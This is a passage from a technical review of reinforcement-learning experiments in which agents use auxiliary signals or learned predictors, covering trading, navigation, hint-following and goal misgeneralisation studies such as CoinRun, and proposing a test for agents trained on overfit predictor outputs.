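In *Asynchronous Deep Double Duelling Q-Learning for Trading-Signal Execution*, Nagy, Calliess and Zohren (2023) trained an agent to trade Apple shares in a simulator that replays real NASDAQ orders. Ten times a second, the agent could offer to buy or sell one share at one of three prices, or do nothing. It could own up to ten shares, or bet on a falling price by owing up to ten. Its own market data included the best current prices, the number of shares on offer at those prices, and the recent history of both.

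The signal was a forecast of whether the average price over the next ten seconds would be lower than the current price, about the same, or higher. Nagy and colleagues generated it from the true future price, which let them control its accuracy. At each step they drew three probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, giving the true outcome a parameter of a and the other two a parameter of 1. On average, the true outcome gets a probability of a/(a + 2), compared with 1/3 for an uninformative forecast. The agent received a running average that combined 90% of the previous forecast with 10% of the new draw.

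The baseline for the agent was a fixed rule that received the same forecast. The rule bought immediately whenever a rise was the most probable outcome and sold immediately whenever a fall was, until it reached the limit of ten shares. The agent trained on the first hour of each trading day over four and a half months, and the test covered the following six weeks.

| Noise | a | Average probability of the true outcome, per draw | Agent's lead over the fixed rule | Steps on which the agent chose to do nothing |
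|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1.1 | 35.5% | 32.2 points | 24.5% |
| Medium | 1.3 | 39.4% | 14.8 points | 43.8% |
| Low | 1.6 | 44.4% | 20.7 points | 7.8% |

The lead is the difference in total return over the test period, in percentage points. With the noisiest forecast, the fixed rule lost money and the agent roughly broke even.

The agent also traded less as the forecast got noisier, while the fixed rule traded more because a noisy forecast changes direction more often. Nagy and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent learned to trust better forecasts more. This is reasonable, because an agent that only followed the forecast would have traded more on the noisy one, as the rule did. The share of steps on which the agent did nothing doesn't follow the same order. Both measures of reliance are indirect, but this share is the poorer one because an agent at its limit may choose to trade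 without placing an order.

The training reward initially included a bonus for holding shares in the forecast's direction. This bonus faded out during training, so an agent with a poor forecast had to unlearn some of its early reliance on it. It did not always manage this. When Nagy and colleagues repeated the experiment with data from 2022, the agent with the noisiest forecast did about as badly as the losing fixed rule, although it would have done better by not trading at all. They suggest that the agent, which explored by taking occasional random actions, never found that option. An hour contains 36,000 decisions, so occasional random pauses may rarely produce a long stretch without trading.

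Each policy faced the same noise level in testing as in training. The results therefore show that the policies calibrated somewhat to a stable signal but failed at the noisiest level. To imitate an overfit predictor, the experiment would have to train an agent on the low-noise forecast and then switch it to the high-noise one.

### A portfolio signal that got worse after training

Halperin and Itkin (2026), in *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization*, also built a signal from true future prices, which they call an "engineered oracle". Their policy divides money among 14 exchange-traded funds and pays a cost for every trade. The signal for fund i on day t is

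z = √q × r/(σ√Δt) + √(1 − q) × ε,

where r is the fund's true return over the next day, σ√Δt is the typical size of its daily moves, and ε is random noise with a variance of 1. The parameter q sets the signal's quality, from pure noise at 0 to perfect foresight at 1. It is also the R² that the signal should achieve when used to predict the next day's return. Halperin and Itkin note that real forecasts of daily returns rarely reach an R² of 0.01, so their values of 0.1 and 0.2 are far better than anything available in practice.

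The table gives results for 31-day test periods. The Sharpe ratio is the annual return divided by its volatility, and a turnover of 1 means the policy traded the portfolio's full value once.

| Policy | Sharpe ratio | Annual return | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts in each fund, no signal | 1.07 | 10.9% | 0.20 |
| Learned policy, q = 0.1 | 1.12 | 9.0% | 0.54 |
| Learned policy, q = 0.2 | 1.49 | 12.3% | 1.15 |

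Doubling q roughly doubled the amount of trading and clearly improved the Sharpe ratio. With the weaker signal, the policy earned less than the equal-weight portfolio but took less risk. The difference between 1.07 and 1.12 means little because the 120 test periods start one day apart and overlap heavily.

These results are weaker evidence about learning than the trading agent's, because Halperin and Itkin built some of the signal's use into the policy. The policy's formula for holdings includes a term that moves them directly towards what the signal favours. They could have taken this term from the trained network instead, but found that the formula worked better.

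One comparison shows that low reliance on a signal need not come from distrust of it. A version of the policy chose how fast to trade instead of choosing its holdings directly. With the q = 0.2 signal, it had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08 and a turnover of 0.24, almost the same as the equal-weight portfolio. It traded too gradually to reach the holdings implied by the signal before the period ended. Changing the signal and measuring the effect on holdings would therefore have shown little reliance, whatever the policy had learned about the signal's quality.

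The signal's quality also differed between training and testing, by accident. With q = 0.2, its R² was 0.23 in training and 0.115 in testing. The formula divides each return by the fund's average volatility over the whole seven years. In a calm period the true returns are smaller, so they make up less of the signal, while the noise stays the same. Halperin and Itkin give the resulting R² as

qv/(qv + 1 − q),

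where v is the variance of returns in the period divided by their variance over the full seven years. The two measured values correspond to v of about 1.2 in training and 0.52 in testing, a fall of 57%. The equal-weight portfolio supports this explanation, because its volatility fell from 15.5% to 10.2%, which is also a 57% fall in variance.

So the policy's signal was twice as good in training as in testing, although the cause was a calmer market, not memorisation. The policy traded almost as much in testing as in training (1.15 against 1.20). Its lead over the equal-weight portfolio in Sharpe ratio shrank from 0.68 to 0.41. As with the parsers, the weaker signal was still worth using, since this policy had little else to predict returns with. Measuring how much over-trust hurt performance would require comparing this policy with one trained on a signal whose R² was 0.115 throughout.

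### Suggested moves in a grid world

*Guiding Exploration in Reinforcement Learning Through LLM-Augmented Observations* (Jain and Grossmann, 2025) studies agents that receive advice about what to do next. The experiments used BabyAI, a set of tasks in which an agent moves around a grid and follows instructions such as going to a particular door. A language model received a text map of the grid, the agent's recent actions and the instruction, and suggested the next move. The agent, trained with PPO, saw this hint as part of its observation, along with a flag that was 1 when a hint was available. Hints came every five or ten steps. In between, the agent saw a neutral value and a flag of 0.

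The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent succeeded at the end of training. The perfect hints came from BabyAI's built-in planner.

| Task | No hints | Model's hints, every 10 steps | Model's hints, every 5 steps | Perfect hints, every 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Go to a given door | 74.2% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 96.4% |
| Pick up an object described by its location | 17.2% | 18.9% | 29.5% | 42.1% |

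In the hardest task, success rose with the quality of the hints, but in the door task only perfect hints made much difference. Hints could also speed up learning without changing the final result. In the easiest task, agents with the model's hints reached 50% success after 120,000 frames, compared with 1.08 million without hints.

Jain and Grossmann write that agents learn to ignore incorrect suggestions, but they report no test with random or corrupted hints. They checked 30 of the model's hints by hand and found that 73% matched the best move, though with so few hints the true share could plausibly be from about 56% to 86%. An agent that copied every hint would also benefit from mostly correct hints, and more from perfect ones, so the success rates don't show that the agent was selective. The flag doesn't help the agent to be selective either, because it marks only whether a hint is present,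 not whether it is correct. Replacing the hints with random moves after training, and counting how often the agent still followed them, would measure its reliance. Training a new agent with random hints would test whether it can learn to ignore them.

Part of the benefit may also have come from information that the agent lacked. The language model saw the instruction, but the agent apparently did not, since Jain and Grossmann added it in separate runs. In the hardest task, agents given the instruction succeeded 15.9% of the time without hints and 20.4% with them. The hints added 4.5 points for these agents, compared with 12.3 for agents without the instruction, perhaps because agents no longer needed hints to learn which object to pick up. But the instruction alone did not improve on the original 17.2%, so the smaller benefit could also be due to variation between training runs.

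The same language model supplied the hints throughout and had not been fitted to the agent's training levels, so the hints were about as good at the end as at the beginning, unlike those of an overfit predictor.

In some experiments, the learner has to follow the advice it is given. Mesto and Cruz (2025), in *Conservative Bias in Multi-Teacher Learning*, trained such a student to reach a goal that moved every ten episodes. They set the probability that a teacher was available and the probability that it recommended the best move rather than the worst. The student's average reward was 9.23 when both probabilities were 100%, 0.45 when both were 60%, and −14.85 when both were 20%. Without a teacher it was −15.83. Mesto and Cruz interpret the sharp change around 60% as a sign that agents either commit fully to a teacher or ignore it. But their student could not ignore advice, so the threshold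 shows how much bad advice its learning could withstand, not how it judged the teacher.

### An agent that estimates its adviser's reliability

An agent can also treat the reliability of its advice as something to infer. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, gave an agent a suggester whose quality depends on a number λ. In state s, the suggester recommends action σ with probability

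p(σ | s, λ) ∝ exp(λQ(s, σ)),

where Q(s, σ) is the value of that action. If three actions have values of 5, 4 and 3, a suggester with λ = 0 picks each of them a third of the time. With λ = 1 the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%, and with λ = 5 the suggester almost always recommends the best action.

The agent does not know λ. It considers the values 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 and keeps a belief b(s, λ), which is a probability for every combination of state and suggester quality. After taking action a, receiving observation o and hearing suggestion σ, it updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

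b′(s′, λ′) ∝ p(o | a, s′) × p(σ | s′, λ′) × Σ p(s′, λ′ | s, λ, a) b(s, λ).

The sum over all earlier states and qualities gives the probability of each new combination of state and quality before the agent accounts for the new evidence. The other two factors then favour combinations that make the observation and the suggestion likely. Suppose the agent knows the state in the three-action example and thinks λ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the suggester recommends the worst action, the odds become about 3.7 to 1 that its advice is random. If it recommends the best action, the odds become 2 to 1 that its advice is not random. When the agent is unsure of the state, a suggestion changes its belief about both the state and λ.

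Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this in Tag, a game in which the agent chases an opponent it usually cannot see. The table shows the average reward when the agent received suggestions of fixed quality at every step. Rewards closer to zero are better.

| Agent | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receives no suggestions | −10.7 | −10.7 | −10.7 |
| Follows suggestions without modelling reliability | −13.7 | −7.7 | −3.3 |
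| Assumes λ = 5 | −9.7 | −5.1 | −2.8 |
| Infers λ | −8.0 | −5.0 | −2.8 |

With the weakest suggester, following the advice was worse than having none, but weighing it by its inferred reliability, λ, was better than either. Inferring λ worked about as well as knowing it from the start.

In another test, Asmar and Kochenderfer changed the suggester's quality several times and compared an agent that assumed λ was constant with one that allowed a 5% chance of a change at every step. Both started with the same beliefs. When the suggestions became worse, the agent that allowed for change soon recovered most of its performance, while the constant-λ agent kept trusting them for much longer. An agent that always assumed λ = 5 did well while the suggestions were good and badly when they were poor.

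When agents had to use a turn to ask for each suggestion and the suggester was completely random, allowing for changes in λ lowered the average reward. The agent that assumed a constant λ soon stopped asking. It averaged 0.33 requests per game and a reward of −11.28, close to the −10.77 of an agent that never asked. The agent that allowed for change kept checking whether the suggester had improved, and averaged 5.75 requests and a reward of −12.64. The agent that assumed λ = 5 averaged 21.57 requests and a reward of −15.01.

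This is the only experiment here in which the researchers deliberately changed a signal's quality while the agent was using it. The agent could adapt, but it did not learn to do so from rewards. Asmar and Kochenderfer computed its policies with a planning algorithm that had a full model of the game and of how suggestions arise. For the test with changing quality, they also gave the agent an initial belief that the suggestions had a 10% chance of being random. An agent trained by trial and error with a signal that was always good would have had no basis for such a belief.

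The same approach could in principle expose the overfit classifier in the earlier two-door example. There, the photograph and the bit disagree on 26% of training scenes but 45% of new ones, and an agent could count the disagreements without learning where the prize was. If the agent initially thought the bit was equally likely to be 98% or 60% accurate, it would need about 55 new scenes on average to reach odds of 100 to 1 in favor of 60%. This calculation is illustrative and doesn't come from the paper. The agent would need to have a memory that lasts from one scene to the next and to know how reliable its photographs are.

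### Signals that only the critic sees

A designer can also use a signal in training without letting the policy depend on it. Actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts the return. The critic's predictions help judge whether an action turned out better than expected, and only the actor is needed after training. In *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic*, Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2026) study methods that give an additional signal to the critic but not the actor.

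They prove that any signal that depends only on the current state leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. Let h be everything the actor has seen and done so far, and i the signal. The critic's value Q(h, i, a) can vary with the signal, but its average over the signals that can occur with h is the ordinary value Q(h, a). The actor's probabilities depend only on h, so replacing Q(h, a) with Q(h, i, a) doesn't change the expected gradient. A good signal can still make the gradient less noisy. The proof uses exact values, which a trained critic only approximates.

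A useless signal might still make the critic's predictions worse. To test which signals help, Ebi and colleagues created an artificial task in which five numbers describe each state. The actor saw the first two, and the reward depended almost entirely on the last two. They gave the critic different subsets of the five numbers and measured how much its squared error in predicting returns fell compared with a critic that received no signal. The ranges are standard deviations over ten runs.

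| Numbers shown to the critic | Reduction in error | Total return during training |
|---|---|---|
| No additional signal | – | 106,000 |
| 1 and 2, which the actor already sees | −0.014 ± 0.014 | 107,000 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.007 ± 0.016 | 108,000 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 0.064 ± 0.020 | 123,000 |
| All five | 0.056 ± 0.032 | 119,000 |

Ebi and colleagues conclude that features unrelated to the return can make value estimates worse. On average, repeating known numbers slightly increased the error, and adding the irrelevant third number slightly reduced the benefit of the last two. But both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, which used messages optimised to do harm, provides much stronger evidence that inputs without new information can disrupt learning.

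They also propose a test that a designer can run before training an agent to check whether a signal is worth including. The test predicts both the return and the signal from the agent's history and action, then checks whether the errors in the two predictions are related. If they are, the signal contains information about the return that the agent's history and action lack. On 250 episodes of random play, the average p-value was 0.44 when the signal contained only the two numbers the actor already saw, and 0.035 when it also included both of the numbers that determined the reward. The test was less sensitive when the signal included only one of the numbers that determined the reward, with average p-values of 0.12 and 0.19.

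This test would not detect an overfit predictor. It uses cross-fitting for its own prediction models, but the signal would still come from a classifier that had memorised the training scenes, so the overfit bit would look highly informative.

Showing the classifier's bit only to the critic would keep the actor from over-trusting it at the two doors, because the actor would have to learn to read the photograph. But the actor also could not use the bit later, even if the classifier proved more accurate than the photograph on new scenes.

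## Agents built around a learned predictor: object recognition and task inference

In most of the preceding experiments, researchers set the signal's quality by hand. Many robots act on the output of a trained model instead, and such a model can overfit its training images. Researchers have studied this problem most in robots that search a building for an object.

### Finding an object in an unfamiliar building

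In object-goal navigation, a simulator places the agent in an unfamiliar 3D scan of a real building and gives it an object category to find, such as "chair". The agent has a colour camera, a depth camera and a reading of its own position. It usually has 500 steps to move, turn and stop within one metre of a chair. The scans come from collections such as Gibson, Matterport3D (MP3D) and Habitat-Matterport 3D (HM3D).

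The signal comes from a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of the camera image with a category. Many systems project these labels onto a floor plan and use the resulting map to decide where to go.

Mistakes are serious in this task because stopping ends the episode. Luo, Yue and colleagues (2022) point out in *Stubborn* that if the agent needs 100 steps to reach its goal, one false detection in the first 99 makes it fail. Suppose, for illustration, that false detections occur independently on 1% of frames. The agent would then avoid one for 99 frames only 37% of the time, compared with 91% if the rate were 0.1%. A small drop in accuracy between training buildings and new ones could therefore do far more harm here than at the two doors.

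### Replacing predicted labels with true ones

The simulator provides the true label of every pixel, so researchers can replace the segmentation model's output with these labels and leave the rest of the system unchanged. This usually raises the success rate sharply.

Among systems that have not learned to rely on a predictor, *MOPA* (Raychaudhuri, Campari and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest gain from replacing predicted labels with true ones. On HM3D, its agent succeeded in 30% of episodes with predicted labels and 64% with true ones. The agent recognized objects with Detic, a general-purpose detector that was not trained further. Its steering policy had learned to reach given coordinates and never received object labels, so it could not have learned to rely on them too much, and the gain reflects only Detic's mistakes.

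Raychaudhuri and colleagues also tested a task in which the agent visits several objects in a set order. With true labels, it succeeded 81% of the time, whether the objects were coloured cylinders or realistic household items. With a detector trained for the task, it succeeded 52% of the time with cylinders and 29% with realistic items. The objects stood in the same places in both versions, so the difference came from how hard the objects were to recognise.

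*PONI*, by Ramakrishnan, Chaplot and colleagues (2022), trained a network on maps of the training buildings to predict where to look for an object. Replacing the segmentation model's labels with true ones raised success from 73.6% to 86.5% on Gibson and from 31.8% to 58.2% on MP3D. For Gibson, the segmentation model had trained on images from the same buildings as the network. But the network's training maps had true labels, so it never saw the segmentation model's in-sample predictions. It could therefore over-trust the imperfect labels it had to use later.

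The gain from substituting true labels at test time cannot show whether an agent relies too much on its predictor. Suppose two agents choose between two doors, and both follow a predicted bit that is right on 60% of new scenes. Only one also has a photograph, which is right 75% of the time. Replacing the bit with the correct answer raises both scores from 0.60 to 1.00, although only the agent with the photograph relies too much on the bit. Retraining on held-out predictions would raise that agent's score to 0.75 and leave the other's at 0.60. To detect over-reliance, researchers have to change the predictions used in training.

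### Which part of the system uses the labels?

Luo, Yue and colleagues examined two winners of the Habitat Challenge, an annual contest in object-goal navigation. The 2020 winner, SemExp, used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to choose where to explore. Once the target appeared on the map, a built-in rule sent the agent to it.

SemExp succeeded 56.5% of the time with true labels. When Luo, Yue and colleagues shuffled the map's object categories, success fell only to 54.7%. Giving the exploration policy the wrong target, such as a toilet instead of a table, lowered success to 55.0%. They conclude that the learned policy made almost no use of the labels, and that true labels helped because the agent made fewer false detections.

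This is close to a test of reliance, but it measures success instead of actions, so it would not detect a change of route if the agent still found the target. PONI's results support the same conclusion. Removing the part that estimates how close each unexplored area is to the target lowered success by less than one percentage point on both sets of buildings.

In *Auxiliary Tasks and Exploration Enable ObjectGoal Navigation*, Ye, Batra and colleagues (2021) used PPO to train the 2021 winner to choose every movement itself, without a built-in rule for approaching the target. Besides the segmented image, the agent received a number giving the share of the image that the target occupied. Training an agent without that number reduced success from 34.4% to 20.3%, although the agent could have worked it out from the labels it already had. This fits the finding that networks favour features that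 are easy to extract. When the agent had to predict the number instead of receiving it, success was only 17.7%, the reverse of what Mirowski and colleagues found for depth.

### A segmentation model that overfits

Ye and colleagues also come closest to testing an overfit predictor. Their segmentation model, RedNet, was trained on 100,000 views of MP3D buildings, and they describe it as greatly overfit. The version their agents used, which recognised the 21 target categories, found on average 92% of a category's pixels in training views but only 39% in new buildings.

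Two agents were trained entirely on true labels, then tested with both true and predicted labels. One had a fixed camera and the other could tilt its camera up and down. The table gives their success rates.

| Agent | Training buildings, true labels | Training buildings, RedNet's labels | New buildings, true labels | New buildings, RedNet's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed camera | 50.3% | 36.0% | 43.3% | 34.4% |
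| Tilting camera | 56.0% | 21.7% | 58.0% | 30.8% |

Predicted labels did slightly more harm in the training buildings than in new ones, even though RedNet was more accurate in the training buildings. For the fixed camera, the loss was 14.3 points in training buildings and 8.9 in new ones, and for the tilting camera it was 34.3 and 27.2. If RedNet's overfitting had caused most of the loss, the loss should have been smaller in the training buildings. Most of these figures come from 300 episodes and have margins of about five points, so the difference may be due to chance, but they are no evidence that overfitting was the main problem.

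Ye and colleagues offer another explanation. The agent with the tilting camera had learned to look at the floor most of the time, perhaps because the floor gives a simple and steady image. RedNet had trained only on forward-facing views and labelled the floor poorly, even in buildings from its training data. Its labels also flickered from one frame to the next, and the agent responded by turning back and forth.

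Ye and colleagues then trained the agents for another 10 million frames in the training buildings with RedNet's labels, which were in-sample predictions. In new buildings, the tilting agent's success rose from 30.8% to 34.6%. The fixed agent's success fell from 34.4% to 33.1%, which is within the margin of error, but its routes became clearly less efficient. They suggest that both agents may have picked up RedNet's overfitting, and that the tilting agent gained more from learning to cope with unstable labels.

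That explanation remains a guess, because they report no agent that received the extra training with held-out predictions, which would show the effect of overfitting, or with true labels, which would show the effect of further practice. The tilting agent's improvement does show that training on in-sample predictions can work better than training on perfect labels. One likely reason is that RedNet made many errors even on its training views, where, averaged across categories, only 39% of the pixels it assigned to a category belonged there. The agents could therefore learn about false detections, though they saw too few missed objects.

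Luo, Yue and colleagues accounted for the risk of overfitting in their own system, which also used RedNet. Before the system stops, a second classifier predicts whether a detected object is really the target. Its four numerical inputs include how many frames have shown the object's location and how confident RedNet has been about the object. They trained this classifier on the validation buildings because RedNet had already been trained on the training buildings. The classifier could therefore learn from held-out RedNet predictions without cross-fitting.

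The second classifier raised success on the official test from 22.2% to 23.7%. Luo, Yue and colleagues did not train a version on in-sample predictions, so the benefit of using held-out ones is unknown.

### The task in 2025 and 2026

These systems are several years old, and success rates have since risen considerably. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 85.3% on Gibson for a system with a policy trained by reinforcement learning, compared with 98% for human experts given the same observations. On HM3D, *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026) reports 73.6% for a system without task-specific training, up from 63.6% for an earlier system of that kind.

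Object recognition still limits performance. Wang and colleagues paired different recognition models with a hand-written exploration rule, which cannot learn to over-trust anything. The success rate was 77.7% with a general-purpose model, 83.8% with the same kind of model fine-tuned on Gibson images, and between 76.0% and 77.6% with three newer alternatives. Training a recognition model on similar buildings can therefore be worthwhile even if it overfits to them somewhat. *CSG-Nav* (November 2026) still aims to reduce false arrivals, where the agent stops in the wrong place.

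Some newer systems also train on signals closer to those they will receive in use. *FOM-Nav* (Chabal, Chen et al., 2025) generates its training examples with the same automatic mapping process that the robot uses later, instead of using maps with true labels. This exposes the system to segmentation errors during training, but the errors will still be too rare if the segmentation model has already trained on the same buildings.

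Other systems avoid part of the problem by relying less on a fixed list of categories. *ABot-N0* (2026) describes a large model that navigates from colour images alone. Its success rate was only 1.3% lower on new object categories than on those seen in training, compared with a 14.2% drop for an earlier system, MTU3D. This comparison covers new object categories, so it does not show how a policy responds when a separate predictor becomes less accurate.

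### Inferring which task the agent faces

A predictor can also tell an agent what task it is facing. In meta-reinforcement learning, an agent trains on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. It might have to find a target whose location changes between episodes, for example. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, treat the task w as a hidden part of the state. Like Asmar and Kochenderfer's agent, which estimated its adviser's quality, the agent can keep a belief b(w) about the task and update it by Bayes' rule. After it takes action a in state x, receives reward r and arrives in state x′, the new belief is:

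b′(w) ∝ P(r, x′ | x, a, w) × b(w).

The formula does not depend on why the agent chose the action, so a network can learn to form beliefs from experience gathered by older versions of the policy.

Exact calculation is rarely practical, so Humplik and colleagues trained a *belief network* to predict the task from the agent's history. During training, the simulator supplied the correct answer, such as the target's location. The policy received the activity of the belief network's second-to-last layer along with its own observations. The reward did not change the belief network's weights, so that network learned only to predict the task. In early trials, the policy instead received random samples from the belief, which worked less well, perhaps because a single sample does not show how uncertain the network is.

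The belief network fits the definition of an auxiliary predictor, except that it learns at the same time as the policy. Both learn from the same fixed set of tasks, so the policy receives only in-sample predictions during training. On a new task, the belief network may be less accurate or too confident.

In most experiments, Humplik and colleagues trained agents on 100 tasks and tested them on 1,000 others. Their four main environments included a simulated cheetah that had to run at an unknown speed and a four-legged robot that had to find a target on a semicircle. The agent with a belief network did better in all four environments than agents trained without the correct answers. They varied the number of training tasks and report that 100 were typically enough for agents to do well on new ones.

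In Numpad, a harder environment, a rolling robot had to visit tiles on a three-by-three grid in a hidden order. The agents trained on 90% of the 704 possible sequences, which gave them more than 600 training tasks, but they did not fully generalise to the rest.

Agents overfitted more when the belief network learned to predict an expert's actions, or a code for each task produced by another network, than when it predicted the sequence itself. A predictor's training target can therefore affect how well the whole agent generalises. But these results do not show whether the policy relied too heavily on a poor belief or the belief contained less useful information about new tasks. The policy may also have memorised some training tasks by itself.

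Numpad's training also guarded against dependence on the true sequence, which the agent could see in training but not in testing. Training hid between zero and four of the sequence's entries at random. It hid all four in about a fifth of episodes, so the agent had to learn to search without help.

Humplik and colleagues also used an *information bottleneck*, which adds noise to a network's internal representation and penalises the information passing through it. On the semicircle task, a stronger bottleneck narrowed the gap between the belief network's error on stored experience and its error on experience from the current policy. This gap is different from the one between training tasks and new tasks, but both arise when a predictor is applied to data unlike its training data.

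### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have tested the overfit case directly. Such a test would train one agent on a predictor's in-sample output and another on its held-out output, then compare the agents in new contexts. Ye and colleagues trained agents on in-sample predictions but had no held-out or shuffled control. Humplik and colleagues tested agents on new tasks but did not vary whether the belief network had been trained on the same tasks as the policy.

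The navigation setting would suit such a test. Researchers could divide the 61 MP3D training buildings into folds and use cross-fitting to produce held-out labels for each building. One group of agents would train on these labels, a second on in-sample labels, and a third on labels taken from unrelated images. Researchers would then test all three groups in new buildings with the same segmentation model. If the second group did worse than the first, in-sample training would be the likely cause, although the cross-fitted models would have slightly less training data. The third group would show whether agents can learn to ignore uninformative labels. To compare how much the groups rely on the labels, researchers could change the labels during the test and record each agent's next action.

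## Experiments on agents with misleading observations

The overfit case remains untested, but researchers have studied a closely related problem for years. In their experiments, part of the agent's ordinary observation correlates with success during training but not afterwards. These experiments have no separate predictor, so applying their results to the two doors requires a further inference.

### The clock in Sonic

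In an early example, *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving to the right, and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which show the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer in the corner of the screen. An agent that plays a level the same way each time is always in the same place at the same moment, so it can choose its next action from the timer alone. Agents that saw only the scoreboard still reached the training target of 5,000 points.

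Covering the scoreboard during training raised the average test reward from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. Both rewards are still far below 5,000, so the scoreboard was probably not the only problem. The saliency maps also highlighted clouds and background textures.

Song and colleagues describe such cases by splitting the observation into two parts:

observation = h(f(s), g_θ(s)).

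Here s is the true state and θ identifies the level. The function f encodes the state the same way on every level, g_θ encodes it differently on each level, and h combines the two. Both f and g_θ can be perfectly informative on a training level, but only what the agent learns about f generalizes to new levels.

An invented example shows why training may not separate a reliable input from a misleading one. Suppose the best action is a number s. The agent sees s and a second number, which equals s on the training level but −s on a new one. It computes its action as k₁ times the first number plus k₂ times the second, so any weights that add up to 1 give the best action in training. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent on the squared error updates them identically, and each ends at ½. On the new level the two terms cancel, so the agent's action is always 0.

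Song and colleagues prove a similar result for a one-step linear control problem, where gradient descent cannot remove the weight on the level-specific part. In longer linear problems, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs. Adding layers or widening them reduced the gap, even though the extra linear layers did not let the policy compute anything new.

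They also built image versions of standard control tasks, with f filling one half of the picture and g_θ the other. To test memorisation, they showed networks only the g_θ half. On a linear control problem, a simple convolutional network memorised 30 levels but not 50. A network called IMPALA memorised two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA could not memorise even two. Zhang and colleagues found the reverse in mazes, where larger networks memorised more. Size alone does not explain the results, because the simple network and the smaller IMPALA have almost the same number of parameters (600,000 and 622,000). Song and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's residual connections, which let information skip layers, discourage memorisation.

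Resistance to memorising would give an agent little protection against an overfit classifier, because the classifier has already done the memorising.

### Recognition regret and decision regret

Hüyük and colleagues, who used the coloured-key mazes to tell unread evidence from misused evidence, measure the two shortfalls as follows:

recognition regret = best possible return − best return achievable with the agent's features

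decision regret = best return achievable with the agent's features − the agent's actual return

In one worked example, an agent moves among three states, one of which gives a reward, and sees a noisy picture of the current state. The best possible discounted return is 4.263. If the agent's image-processing part names a state at random 10% of the time, the best choice of actions yields 3.992, so the recognition regret is 0.271. If the part that chooses actions also chooses them at random 10% of the time, the return falls to 3.680, which adds a decision regret of 0.312.

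On new two-door scenes, the photograph is right 75% of the time and the bit 60%. An agent that reads both but follows the bit scores 0.60, with a decision regret of 0.15. An agent that never learned to read photographs also scores 0.60, but its regret of 0.15 is recognition regret. A designer therefore cannot tell from the score alone whether retraining the final layers would be enough.

Hüyük and colleagues also trained an agent in the same mazes with all colours hidden. It had no measurable regret in training or in the test mazes, so the task was easy to learn without the misleading feature.

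### Habits that create shortcuts

The researchers designed the training mazes to make the key colours misleading. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show in *Bad Habits* that an agent's own behaviour can also create a misleading correlation, which they call *policy confounding*.

The main example is the Frozen T-Maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal at the left end of a maze, then has to walk to the goal of the same colour at the right end. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the correct goal, −1 for reaching the wrong one, and −0.1 for each step. The signal is visible only at the start, but the agent can remember what it saw.

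The shortcut develops in three steps:

1. While the agent wanders, its position reveals nothing about the signal, so it has to remember the colour.
2. It learns the quickest routes, going up after a green signal and down after a purple one.
3. Once it always takes those routes, its position reveals the colour, and the network can stop using the remembered signal without losing any reward.

The formal definition compares what a feature predicts when the agent acts by habit with what it predicts when an intervention sets the feature. For example, an agent that reaches the green goal by habit always gets +1, but one placed there by an outside force gets +1 or −1, depending on the signal.

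Suau and colleagues tested agents in a maze with added ice, which pushes them from one route to the other. An agent that relies only on its position then heads for the wrong goal. With PPO, performance on the icy maze rose at first, then fell as the agents settled into their routes. The training maze never changed, and every position the ice pushed agents into was also possible there.

DQN, a method that learns from stored past experience, avoided the problem when it stored 100,000 steps. With only 10,000, recent behavior dominated the stored experience and performance on the icy maze fell. Continuing to take random actions 10% of the time prevented the drop. Replacing 20% of the PPO agents' actions with random ones also worked in the Frozen T-Maze, but random noise was not enough in another maze, where the agent had to fetch a key before walking to a door. The agent learned to act as if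 it had the key whenever it was near the door.

These environments are tiny, and Suau and colleagues leave open how common the effect is in realistic ones. The Sonic clock appears to be an example in a larger environment, since the time reveals the agent's position only while the agent keeps to its routine.

### Running past the coin

An agent can also stay competent while pursuing the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this failure *goal misgeneralisation* and distinguish it from a loss of capability, in which the agent gets stuck or dies. They trained agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

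The success rate understates this failure. In a later paper also called *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5% because the coin often lies on the agent's path. More levels of the same kind would not have helped, because the coin's position was a fixed rule of the training set, not a chance correlation.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably, and raising that share helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere.

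The 2% result is striking because an agent that runs to the end loses little training reward, only about 0.8% if it still gets the coin in 59% of the random levels. The two-door bit is also wrong on 2% of training scenes, yet the theory predicts that the agent will keep following it.

A few exceptions can correct a shortcut if the agent's own evidence is at least as reliable as the shortcut in training. A visible coin always marks the reward, so an agent that heads for it gains on the unusual levels and loses nothing on the rest. With an overfit predictor, the agent's own evidence is less reliable in training. An agent that follows its photograph over the bit gains 15 of the 20 scenes where the bit is wrong but loses about 245 of the 980 where the bit is right.

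Exceptions also have to make the shortcut less rewarding. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues placed the reward, a piece of cheese, within a region around the top right corner. Agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large, perhaps because going there usually brought them near the cheese.

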